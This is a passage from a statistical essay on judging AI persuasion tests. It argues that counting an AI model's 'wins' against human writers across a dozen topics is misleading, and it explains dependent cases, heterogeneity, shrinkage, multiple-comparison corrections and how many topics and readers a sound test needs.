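If the model's texts and the human-written articles were equally persuasive, chance alone would produce a significant difference at the 5% level in 5% of cases, half of them in the model's favour. The model would therefore have a 2.5% chance of a significant win in each case and would average 12 × 0.025 = 0.3 wins. The chances of no wins, one win and two wins are 73.8%, 22.7% and 3.2%, which leaves 0.3% for three or more.

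OpenAI might have used a one-sided test, with the whole 5% false-positive rate on the side where the model is ahead. A model exactly as persuasive as the human text would then average 0.6 wins in twelve and would score three or more 2.0% of the time, so three wins are still hard to attribute to luck. The model was very probably better than the human text in at least one comparison, though not necessarily in all three that it won.

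So the same sentence could be weak evidence that GPT-4o was behind or strong evidence that it was sometimes ahead. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) warn about this kind of wording in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of a standard handbook on combining medical studies. They give the example "3 of 10 studies showed improvement" and object that readers may be unable to tell how the writers decided that a study showed improvement.

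### What if the cases are not independent?

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent of one another, but three common features of persuasion tests can make them dependent.

- **Two formats per topic.** If researchers compare an article and a chatbot with the same human article, an unlucky result for the human article helps the model twice.
- **Shared readers.** If the same people read the model's texts on every topic, and they happen to be unusually easy to persuade, the model's measured effect rises on every topic. Assigning people separately for each topic mostly prevents this.
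- **Shared control groups.** A single control group is harmless, because it cancels out of the difference. It doesn't cancel if the chatbot has one control group and the human articles have another, and researchers use each group for several cases.

Becker (2007), in *Multivariate Meta-Analysis*, describes shared groups and repeated measurements of the same people as standard reasons why results are dependent.

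Comparing both of a model's formats with the same human article makes a score of three wins or fewer more likely by chance. Suppose a test covers six topics, the model supplies an article and a chatbot on each, and all the texts and chats are equally persuasive. On each topic, the human article's measured effect is equally likely to be the lowest, middle or highest of the three, so the model gets two wins, one win or none, each with probability ⅓. Six topics give 3⁶ = 729 equally likely combinations, of which 78 contain three wins or fewer. The chance is therefore 10.7%, instead of the 7.3% for twelve independent comparisons.

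| Chance between equals | Twelve independent cases | Six topics, two formats each |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer wins, if any lead counts | 7.3% | 10.7% |
| Three or more wins, if only significant leads count (2.5% per case) | 0.3% | about 0.7% |

If OpenAI's twelve instances combine, as guessed, three topics, two political leanings and two AI formats, its test has this same structure, with six human baselines instead of six topics.

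To find how many independent cases would carry the same information as a set of dependent ones, researchers divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between any two results from the same group. When two formats share a human baseline and all groups of readers are the same size, their differences from that baseline have a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is then 1 + (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5, so the twelve cases carry as much information about the aggregate difference as eight independent ones. The wins themselves have a correlation of only ⅓, so for counting wins the twelve cases are equivalent to nine independent ones.

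The loss of information could be greater if liberals and conservatives read the same human article on each topic. One unusually good article about immigration would then lower the model's chances of winning in four comparisons. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, twelve cases would provide only as much information as 4.8 independent ones.

The correlation differs a lot between tests, so researchers have to estimate it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula on real AI evaluations. In a set of school maths problems, variants of the same question had a correlation of about 0.74. Drawing 100 problems from 10 question templates instead of 100 templates raised the standard deviation of a model's score from 2.65 to 9.24 percentage points. In a programming test, tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about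 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Researchers also can't reliably correct for having very few groups in a test after running it. Qiu tried the usual method, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. When the 40 programming tasks came from two projects, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. A test with three political topics would have a similar problem.

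### How can a worse model win three times?

Imagine a test with twelve topics, and one article by the model and one by a professional on each. Every article has its own 300 readers, and their opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error for a single topic is

s = 25 × √(2/300) = 2.04 points

and the standard error of the aggregate difference is 2.04/√12 = 0.59 points.

If the model's article were truly 1.4 points less persuasive on every topic, the model would still win a topic whenever chance added more than 1.4 points in its favour. That gap is 0.69 standard errors, so this would happen about 25% of the time. The model would therefore win three of the twelve topics on average, although it wouldn't be better on any of them. In about 92% of repetitions, it would win between one and five.

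The win rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of topics on which a model is better. That share is zero here, but the expected win rate is 25%. The expected win rate also depends on how many readers the researchers recruit:

| Readers per article | Standard error for one topic (points) | Expected wins out of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4.08 | 4.4 |
| 300 | 2.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,200 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
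| 4,800 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The model and the professionals are the same in every row, so a developer could raise the model's win rate from 8% to 37% just by running a smaller experiment. Since OpenAI didn't publish how many readers took part in its test, nobody outside the company can tell which row that test resembles.

The average of the twelve differences is much more informative than the number of wins. If the average came out at its true value of −1.4 points, the 95% interval would run from −2.6 to −0.2, so the deficit would be statistically significant. The average will vary between repetitions, but it would be significantly below zero in about 66% of them, while the sign test would detect the deficit in only 40%.

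This happens because a count of wins ignores the size of each lead. When the differences are small and the errors follow a bell curve, a test based on wins needs about 1.6 times as many cases as a test based on the average difference.

Three invented results from this twelve-topic test show how much a count leaves out. The model wins three topics in each of them:

| Average lead in the three wins | Average difference in the nine losses | Aggregate difference | 95% interval for these topics |
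|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.2 |
| +3.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.2 to 1.2 |
| +6.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o was not more persuasive in aggregate rules out a result like the bottom row, where the model is clearly ahead. It is consistent with both of the other rows, including the top one, where the professionals are clearly ahead.

The two meanings of "exceeded" also differ greatly in this example. A significant win requires a lead of 1.96 × 2.04 = 4.0 points. A model that is truly 1.4 points behind on every topic would get three ordinary wins about a quarter of the time, but three or more significant wins only about once in 70,000 tests. Three significant wins would add up to at least 12 points, so if the aggregate difference were zero, the other nine topics would have to average at least 1.3 points in the humans' favour. The model would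 then be much better than the professionals at some topics and worse at others, rather than slightly worse at all of them.

### Why statisticians distrust vote counting

Researchers who review many studies of one question sometimes count how many support each answer, a method statisticians call *vote counting*. Its best-known criticism dates from 1980. As Becker recounts, the statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed that with the usual method, which counts statistically significant results, more evidence can lead to worse decisions.

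The twelve-topic example can reproduce this. Suppose the model is truly 2 points more persuasive on every topic, and the researchers will declare it better if it wins significantly on more than half of them. A significant win requires a measured lead of 4.0 points, so the model has only a 16% chance of one on each topic.

With three topics, the model needs two significant wins, and the researchers reach the right conclusion 7% of the time. With twelve topics it needs seven, and that rate falls to 0.1%. If they had averaged the differences instead, they would have found a significant lead 40% of the time with three topics and 92% with twelve.

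Song and Tseng (2014) explain in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis* that as the number of studies grows, the share with significant results approaches the chance that any one study is significant. If that chance is 16% and the rule requires more than 50%, adding studies makes the rule more likely to fail.

This criticism applies to a rule that requires a majority. A developer could instead treat a few significant wins as a warning, and three in twelve would be a reasonable one if the cases were independent. But that rule also depends on the number of readers. If the developer recruited more readers, a model with a real lead on a few topics would have more significant wins without being any more persuasive.

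McKenzie and Brennan call counting by significance "unacceptable". They accept counting by direction, which treats any lead as a win, when studies don't report enough information to combine their effects. They note that even this method ignores the size of the effects and the size of each study, and they advise reporting such counts alongside any available effect estimates.

Nikolakopoulos is less willing to accept counts of which side won, because the sign test assumes either no difference anywhere or the same chance of winning in every case. Suppose a model is slightly better than the humans on ten topics, with a 55% chance of winning each, and much worse on two, with a 5% chance on each. The model is better on most topics, but a sign test is five times as likely to show it to be significantly worse (2.5%) as significantly better (0.5%).

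Nikolakopoulos concedes that this example is extreme. It is also less paradoxical than it looks, because two large deficits could outweigh ten tiny leads and make the model worse on average. A count of wins doesn't show whether a model is better on most topics or better on average, and a developer assessing risk may care about either.

Counting results by direction is useful to reviewers who can't obtain the underlying numbers, but OpenAI ran the experiment and had the estimated effect of every article and chatbot. It could have published the twelve differences with their standard errors in a twelve-row table, which would have made clear what "exceeded" meant.

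## Are the individual wins real?

A model can lose to professional writers on average and still be better than them on some topics. This may have been true of GPT-4o, but three wins in twelve don't show that it was. To find out, researchers need the size of each difference and, ideally, a second test of the topics it won.

### Two models with the same score

In the twelve-topic example, each article has 300 readers and the standard error for one topic is 2.04 points. Two very different models could easily win three topics in that test:

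- The *uniform* model is 1.4 points less persuasive than the professionals on every topic.
- The *mixed* model is 3 points more persuasive on three topics and 2.9 points less persuasive on the other nine.

Both models are about 1.4 points behind on average. The uniform model wins 3.0 topics in a typical test, all by chance. The mixed model wins 3.5, because it usually wins its three strong topics and sometimes wins another by chance.

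A score of exactly three wins would occur in 26% of tests of the uniform model and 46% of tests of the mixed one. Such a score is weak evidence for the mixed model, favouring it by a factor of only 1.8.

### Does the difference vary between topics?

The sizes of the differences distinguish the two models much better. Under the uniform model, chance alone should scatter the twelve results by about 2 points around their average, while the scatter should be wider under the mixed model.

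A statistic called Cochran's Q measures whether the scatter is larger than chance would produce. If every topic has the same standard error s, researchers calculate it as follows:

1. Average the differences between model and human over all topics.
2. Subtract this average from each topic's difference, and square the result.
3. Add up the squares and divide by s². The answer is Q.
4. Compare Q with the values that chance would produce if the true difference were the same on every topic. With k topics, these values follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and their average is k − 1.

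The four-policy example from the first section had differences of −3, +2, −1 and −2 points, which average −1. The deviations from that average are −2, 3, 0 and −1, and their squares add up to 14. With 500 readers per article and a standard deviation of 30, s² is 3.6, so Q is 14/3.6, or 3.9. If chance alone made the differences vary, Q would average 3 and would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. The model's single win is therefore no reason to think that its true performance varies between policies.

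With twelve topics, Q averages 11 for the uniform model, and the 5% cut-off is 19.7. For the mixed model, Q averages about 30 and exceeds the cut-off in about 85% of tests. The two models have nearly identical win counts, but calculating Q from the same data would usually show that the mixed model's performance varies by topic.

A non-significant Q is much less informative, because the test often misses real variation. *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* warns that this happens especially when there are few studies. Having few readers causes the same problem. With 75 readers per article instead of 300, Q would detect the mixed model's variation in only about 24% of tests. The simple version of Q also requires independent cases, so it would be wrong for OpenAI's twelve instances if some of them shared a human baseline.

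A significant Q doesn't show that the model is ahead on any topic, because the model might be slightly behind on some and far behind on others. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, distinguishes differences in an effect's size from changes in its direction, which its handbook describes as rare.

The experiment that compared GPT-4 with political consultants fits this pattern. If the results for its six positions are independent, a rough calculation from the published differences and p-values gives a Q of about 13 or more. This is above the cut-off of 11.1 for six cases, so GPT-4's lead probably varied between positions. But it ranged from a tie to about 6 points, and the consultants were not clearly ahead on any position.

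### What is the best estimate for one topic?

If the aggregate difference is −1.4 points but the model won on immigration by 3 points, using 3 as the estimate for immigration ignores evidence from the other eleven topics that the model is usually behind, and using −1.4 ignores the result on immigration itself.

The best estimate is somewhere between the two. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*, because it moves an unusual result towards the average:

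best estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (measured difference − average)

Here τ is the spread between cases, meaning the standard deviation of the *true* differences. The fraction is the share of the variation in measured differences that is real. If the true difference hardly varies between topics, an unusual result is mostly luck and the formula discards most of it. The table applies the formula to the 3-point win on immigration:

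| Spread between cases, τ (points) | Share of the deviation kept | Best estimate (points) | Chance that the model is truly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1.4 | 0% |
| 1 | 19% | −0.5 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 60% | +1.2 | 78% |

The last column assumes that the true differences follow a bell curve and the researchers know the average and τ exactly. Even with a spread of 2.5 points, the best estimate is less than half the measured lead.

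In practice researchers have to estimate τ, and they can do this from Q:

τ² = s² × (Q − (k − 1))/(k − 1)

If Q is smaller than k − 1, they set τ to zero. A Q of 30 on twelve topics gives τ² = 4.17 × 19/11 = 7.2, so τ is about 2.7 points. Cochrane's handbook describes more accurate methods, but warns that any estimate of the spread is poor when there is little information. A careful report on only twelve topics would show how the best estimate for each win changes across plausible values of τ.

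Some of the spread may come from differences between articles rather than topics. In the experiment with 24 models, the true effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points. If human articles vary as much, and a test uses one article from each side, the choice of articles alone makes τ 3.42 × √2, or 4.8 points. The best estimate for the 3-point win would then be +2.3, so the win would probably be real.

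But it would be a win for one article over another. The model may have written an unusually good article about immigration, or the professional an unusually poor one, so the model's next article on the topic might lose. Newer models may also vary less than those 24 did, since some of the older ones wrote illegible or off-topic messages.

### Twelve chances to be lucky

Medical researchers have the same problem when they divide a trial's patients into subgroups. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, uses the ISIS-2 trial of aspirin to show how misleading subgroup results can be. The trial gave either aspirin or a placebo to about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Within a month, 9.4% of the aspirin group had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the placebo group. Chance alone would produce such a large difference in fewer than one in a million trials.

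The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died with aspirin and 147 with the placebo. It appeared to halve the death rate among Capricorns. So a treatment that clearly worked overall seemed to fail in two of the twelve subgroups, even though there is no good reason to think star signs affect how well aspirin works.

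Peto recommends giving little weight to each subgroup's own result and relying mainly on the overall one. In the formula above, this means assuming τ is close to zero. That is probably too strong an assumption for political topics, because a model could well be better informed about wages than about abortion. But the trial shows that a few exceptions among twelve subgroups need no special explanation.

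Peto's one exception is that a subgroup result deserves somewhat more trust if researchers singled out that subgroup beforehand and predicted the direction of the effect. If OpenAI had predicted that GPT-4o would be ahead on immigration in particular, a win there would be more convincing than one it noticed afterwards.

Researchers who test each topic for significance can also use a stricter cut-off. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests. With twelve topics, a win counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.42%, which raises the required lead from 4.0 to 5.8 points.

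The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, as Anthropic did when it compared its models with human writers. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 1/12 of 5%, the next with 2/12 of 5%, and so on. The largest p-value that passes and all the smaller ones count as significant.

Suppose a model's three wins have p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and the other nine topics are all above 0.05. The cut-offs for the three wins are 0.0042, 0.0083 and 0.0125, so none of the wins passes. But luck alone would rarely produce three wins with p-values below 0.05 in twelve independent topics, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the model was ahead on at least one topic, though they couldn't say which.

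Comparing topics by whether each result was significant is also a mistake. If the model leads by 4.2 points on immigration and 3.6 on the minimum wage, only the lead on immigration is significant. But the leads differ by only 0.6 points, and because each has a standard error of 2.04 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.04 × √2, or 2.9 points. These results are therefore no evidence that the model writes better about immigration than about the minimum wage. Cochrane calls comparing subgroups by significance "extremely misleading" and requires its reviewers to test the difference between subgroups directly.

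### Why significant wins look too large

Significant wins in a small test usually exaggerate the model's lead. In the twelve-topic example, a win is significant only if the measured lead is above 4.0 points. If the model's true lead is 2 points, the measured lead in every significant win would be more than double that, and the average would be 5.1 points.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a type M (magnitude) error. They show that it becomes a problem when an experiment has less than a 50% chance of detecting the true effect. In this example the chance is 16%. At 80%, the usual standard for medical trials, significant estimates are only 12% too large on average.

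They also describe type S (sign) errors, where a significant result is in the wrong direction. These are less common. About 4% of the uniform model's significant differences would be wins, even though the model is worse than the professionals on every topic.

A study of attractive parents shows how serious both errors can be. It reported that 56% of their first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents, a statistically significant difference. Gelman and Carlin point out that most known influences change the sex ratio by no more than a percentage point or two. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of that size would be in the wrong direction 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

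Gelman and Carlin's calculation requires a plausible estimate of the true effect from outside the experiment, since the measured effect may be exaggerated. Earlier comparisons of models and human writers could provide one. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference close to zero, with a spread of very roughly 3 points between experiments. A developer that measured a 7-point lead on one topic should therefore expect a smaller lead if it repeated the test.

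Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since described these calculations as mainly rhetorical, not a method he would use in practice. They are still a useful warning about small tests, but shrinkage is more useful for correcting a particular win because it gives a new estimate for that topic.

### How one study checked its exceptions

In the 2026 chat experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was more persuasive on average than every group of humans, but some individuals might still have been better than it. To check, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the 43 debaters who received coaching each had one estimate from before the coaching and one from after.

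Without shrinkage, three of the 318 persuaders had estimates significantly above the AI's in a one-sided test at the 5% level. This doesn't show that three people beat the AI, because about 16 would have passed the test by chance if all 318 had been as persuasive as the AI. Far fewer passed, which suggests that most of the persuaders were less persuasive than the AI.

If OpenAI's three wins were statistically significant, luck would produce only 0.3 to 0.6 such wins between equals, so three would be five to ten times as many as expected. In the other test, three wins would be about a fifth as many as luck would produce. A number of wins is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number expected by chance.

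Hackenburg and colleagues also calculated individual estimates with shrinkage. None exceeded the AI's effect of 13.9 points, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the highest estimate was barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7.

Shrinkage pulled the estimates together because each person had few conversations, about 8 for a typical random layperson and 25 for a coached debater. The researchers put the true spread among elite debaters at only 0.7 points, a figure pooled from all the groups because their estimate for the debaters alone was zero. If opinions vary by 18 points after adjusting for people's first answers, a debater with 18 conversations has a standard error of about 4 points. The best estimate for a debater who measured 20 points above the debaters' average would then be only about half a point above it.

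The study is therefore good evidence that people who can match the AI are rare, but it could easily have missed one or two. To find them, the researchers would have needed to invite the apparent winners back for many more conversations.

The results by issue are more convincing, because each issue had far more conversations. The AI was significantly ahead on all ten issues. If the two sides had been equal, the AI would have led on all ten only about one time in a thousand. It was also significantly ahead in 45 of 49 participant subgroups.

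The researchers tested 14 participant characteristics for an effect on the size of the AI's lead, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method to limit false positives. Only knowledge of the issue and prior opinion had an effect. The AI led by 8.7 points among people who had agreed relatively little with the stance beforehand and by 3.7 among those who had agreed more. The researchers note that people who already agree have less room to move, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that humans are better at persuading them.

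### Could someone use the model only where it wins?

A model that loses on average might still be dangerous, because a propagandist could use it only for the three topics where it beats professionals and hire people for the other nine. This argument works only if the wins are real and the propagandist can identify them in advance.

If the propagandist runs the twelve-topic test once and switches to the model wherever it wins, the mixed model adds about 0.5 points per topic on average compared with using professionals throughout. Switching to the uniform model lowers the average by about 0.3 points per topic, because every switch replaces a better article with a worse one.

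Retesting the winning articles on new readers would show which kind of model it is. The table gives the averages for the two models, with 300 new readers for each article:

| | Uniform model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in the first test | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Measured lead on the topics it won | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Measured lead on the same topics in the retest | −1.4 | +1.8 |
| Share of wins that it repeats | 25% | 76% |

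A retest needs new readers, because the first group's answers include any luck that contributed to the wins. Retesting the same articles shows whether a propagandist could use those articles, while testing new articles by the same model shows whether the model is generally persuasive on the topic.

Campaign advertisements provide some evidence about how much messages really differ in persuasiveness. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run through the testing company Swayable, covering 617 video advertisements and about 500,000 people. The archive included every relevant experiment, so the campaigns could not leave out their failures.

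The table shows the average effect on people's choice of candidate, on a 0–100 scale, and the standard deviation of the true effects after allowing for chance:

| Elections | Average effect (points) | Spread between advertisements, τ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, except president | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The spread was about half of the average effect, so one advertisement was often 50% more persuasive than another. The spread was small in absolute terms, and for the 2020 races below president it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

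It was also hard to tell which advertisements would work by looking at them. Research assistants rated features such as tone, emotion, use of facts and type of speaker. Hewitt and colleagues made 39 comparisons across different elections, and only one feature predicted success consistently. "Pushy" advertisements improved opinions of the candidate more, but did not consistently win more votes. The main features together explained at most 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The errata also corrects the 2018 spread from 1.5 to 1.4 points.

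A propagandist would therefore probably need to test articles on readers, and whether that helps depends on how much the articles differ. Suppose a campaign tests five advertisements and runs the highest-scoring one. Suppose also that answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and that each advertisement has the average number of viewers from those elections (479 in 2018 and 717 in the 2020 presidential race). The chosen advertisement would be about 1.2 points better than a typical one in 2018, but only about 0.1 points better in the 2020 presidential race, because the differences between advertisements in that race were so small that they are nearly impossible to distinguish from noise.

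Differences that show up in a test seem to last. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed several studies that had tested policy advertisements and tested them again six months later. Advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better the second time.

The researchers estimate from simulations that testing advertisements would pay off for large campaigns. At $200 per vote, $5 million of untested advertising would win 25,000 votes, and testing would add about 15,000 more. For a campaign with $1 million, testing would add only about 1,600. These figures assume that an advertisement that is 50% better in a survey is also 50% better in a real campaign, which the researchers say nobody has tested.

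In those simulations, each advertisement costs $15,000 to produce and each test participant costs $2.50. A language model would remove most of the production cost for written messages, but not the cost of testing them. Testing five drafts on 500 readers each would cost $6,250, which many organisations could afford.

The selection argument has some merit, but it doesn't depend much on a developer's count of wins. A propagandist with a testing budget could find the model's better articles even if the model had won none of the twelve topics, although a rival could test a professional's drafts in the same way. Without testing, the propagandist would have to rely on the developer's list of wins, which for the uniform model would be due entirely to chance.

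## How many topics and readers does a sound test need?

A persuasion test has two sample sizes, the number of readers and the number of topics. More readers make the result on each tested topic more precise, but only more topics make the overall result a better guide to untested topics. Twelve topics are usually too few for a claim about political writing in general, however many people read the articles.

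### Why more readers can't replace more topics

Suppose the model's true lead over professional writers varies from topic to topic, with a spread τ of 2.5 points. A developer who tests twelve topics might by chance choose several that suit the model, which would make the average over those twelve too high. Surveying more people about the same topics would make that average more precise but would not correct the error.

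With k topics, the standard error of the aggregate difference is

√((τ² + s²)/k)

where s is the standard error for a single topic. Adding readers shrinks s but not τ, because the real differences between topics don't depend on how many people take part. Adding topics reduces the error from both sources.

With unlimited readers, s would be zero, but twelve topics would still leave a standard error of 2.5/√12, or 0.72 points. Because researchers have to estimate the spread from only twelve results, they use a multiplier of 2.20 from the t-distribution instead of the usual 1.96. The margin of error is therefore about 1.6 points.

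The table applies the formula to tests with one article per side on each topic, where readers' opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points:

| Topics | Readers per article | Total readers | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 300 | 7,200 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 28,800 | 1.7 |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 |
| 48 | 75 | 7,200 | 1.4 |
| 48 | 300 | 28,800 | 0.9 |

Spreading 7,200 readers over 48 topics gives a better estimate of the model's general ability than having unlimited readers on 12 topics. With only three topics, the number named on OpenAI's chart for GPT-4o, the multiplier rises to 4.30. Even with unlimited readers, the margin of error would then be 6.2 points, about as large as the whole effect of a typical written message.

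The same arithmetic applies to ordinary AI tests made up of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. Having the model answer each question several times reduces the noise in that question's score, but not the variation between questions. In Miller's example, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, six answers cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

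### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists have discussed this problem since the 1960s. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* credits Coleman (1964) with raising it first, and Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* with making it well known. Clark was writing about words. Suppose people recognise twenty particular nouns faster than twenty particular verbs. If the researchers treat only the people as a sample, they can expect the same result from new people reading the same forty words, but they have not shown that people recognise nouns faster than verbs in general.

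Statisticians call the words a *fixed effect* in such an analysis, and a *random effect* in one that treats them as a sample from a larger set.

Treating a sample as fixed can produce many false positives. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments and found that, in extreme cases, the standard tests could produce at least 10 times the intended rate of false positives.

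A persuasion test can go wrong just as badly if it ignores variation between topics. Suppose the model and the professionals are equally persuasive on average over all possible topics, but the difference between them varies by topic, with a spread (τ) of 2.5 points. If a developer tests twelve topics with 300 readers per article and calculates the standard error from the readers alone, the developer would find a significant difference 22% of the time instead of 5%. The rate rises to 46% with 1,200 readers per article and 70% with 4,800, because extra readers shrink the calculated error much faster than the real one.

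In 1983 the communication researchers Jackson and Jacobs applied the argument to persuasive messages. They wanted researchers to use several messages for each treatment and to count differences between messages as a source of random error (Brashers and Jackson, 1999, *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*). A rival proposal was to use one message per study and combine the studies in a meta-analysis. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* argues that testing many messages together is more dependable and more efficient.

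Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that psychologists still seldom followed this advice. One of their examples is research on racial attitudes that uses photographs of particular Black and white people to represent the two groups.

In their 2026 chat experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues treated the persuaders and participants as samples but the ten policy issues as fixed, so their confidence intervals apply only to the AI's lead on those ten issues. The lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across issues, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2 points. A confidence interval for issues in general would extend roughly 1.5 points either side of the average lead. The main conclusion would still hold, since the AI led by at least 3 points on every issue.

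*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* had 19,145 participants but only two issues. If the two issues were a random sample, the 95% interval for the chatbots' average lead over the human advertisement would run from 1.5 to 13.0 points with the reweighted minimum wage result, and from −13 to 24 points with the unweighted one. The experiment is good evidence about these two issues, but two are too few to estimate how much the lead varies across other issues.

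### When the topics are not a sample

Treating topics as fixed is sometimes correct. An election regulator, for example, might care about only twelve referendum questions. If the test covers all twelve, there are no other topics to generalise to, so τ drops out of the formula. With 300 readers per article and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error then falls from 2.1 points to 1.2.

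Others object that researchers rarely choose their materials at random. Schuurman (2011) summarises an argument by Raaijmakers and colleagues that Clark's correction assumes random sampling, and that the ordinary analysis is adequate if researchers carefully match the items in each condition.

A persuasion test already does some of this matching, because the model and the professional write about the same topic. If readers have fixed views on abortion, both articles will be less persuasive. But matching doesn't remove τ, which is how much the gap between the two sides varies from topic to topic. It makes the comparison fairer on the chosen topics without showing what would happen on others. Chang and Lane likewise write in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* that a fixed-effect analysis doesn't allow conclusions about the wider set of stimuli.

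Sometimes researchers care about a limited list of topics but can't test them all. If they pick k topics at random from a list of T, they can multiply τ² by (1 − k/T). Testing 12 topics out of 20 leaves 40% of τ² and reduces the margin in the example from 2.1 points to 1.6. Qiu found that leaving out this correction overestimated the relative spread of scores on a programming test by 25% to 35%, because the test drew on a large share of the few software projects available.

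A developer who claims that a model is "not more persuasive than professional writing" usually doesn't have a specific list of topics in mind. For a claim that broad, it is safer to treat the test topics as a sample.

### How many readers does one topic need?

The *power* of a test is the chance that it finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. With 300 readers per article and a standard deviation of 25 points, a test on one topic has only about 17% power to detect a 2-point difference.

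Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires this many readers per article:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD²/difference²

The 1.96 is the number of standard errors a measured difference must reach to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time, so the formula adds 0.84 standard errors to raise the chance of a significant result from 50% to 80%. For a 2-point difference, n is about 2,450 readers per article.

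If readers also give their opinions before reading, the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier reduces the relevant standard deviation from 25 to 15 points and the number of readers needed per article to about 880. Detecting a 1-point difference would still require four times as many, or about 3,500 per article.

A developer who wanted 80% power on each of twelve topics would therefore need about 21,000 readers, even with the earlier question, and could still miss differences smaller than 2 points. Estimating the average difference over many topics is more realistic. If the spread between topics is 2.5 points and the test uses the earlier question and 300 readers per article, 18 topics give 80% power to detect an average difference of 2 points. Even with unlimited readers, the developer would need 15 topics to reach 80% power, and twelve topics would give at most about 71%.

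Miller gives a similar formula for comparing two models on a set of questions, and calculates that detecting a 3-percentage-point difference takes about 969 questions. That figure seems too high. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, which should halve the variance of the comparison, but the calculation reduces it by only a third. The corrected figure is about 730. Both figures are far above twelve, although persuasion researchers can manage with fewer topics if their results vary less relative to the difference they want to detect.

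Large studies don't always start from such a calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget and schedule allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per group of human persuaders. This worked because the AI's lead turned out to be large. If it had been 1 point, intervals of about 1.5 points either way would have left the result unclear.

### How many cases does a win rate need?

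Counting wins requires more cases than averaging differences. With twelve cases, the sign test requires at least ten wins, and a model that truly wins 70% of cases would reach that only about 25% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the researchers would need about 50 cases.

Even an extreme result in a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model wins none of twelve cases, the exact 95% interval for its true win rate extends to 26%, so a developer couldn't rule out the model winning one case in five.

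To estimate a win rate to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 96 cases if the true rate is near 50%, or 72 if it is near 25%. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many cases.

### Which intervals suit small tests?

Miller recommends calculating error bars from the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. This is reasonable for a test with 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues object that specialised AI tests often have only tens of questions. They show that on a 20-question test of how well models use software tools, some error bars extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width because a model got every question right or every question wrong.

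The same problems would affect a count of wins over twelve topics:

| Method | 95% interval for 0 wins | 95% interval for 10 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 0% to 0% | 62% to 104% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 26% | 52% to 98% |
| Wilson | 0% to 24% | 55% to 95% |
| Bayesian, with all win rates equally likely at first | 0% to 25% | 55% to 95% |

Either the Wilson interval or the Bayesian one is a good choice for a small number of wins. Both are easy to calculate, and Bowyer and colleagues found that they contained the true rate about as often as they should. In their simulations, intervals from the central limit theorem were too narrow in small tests, and so were those from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results.

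All four methods in the table assume independent cases, so their intervals are too narrow when cases share a human baseline. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped cases also failed in small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every size they tried.

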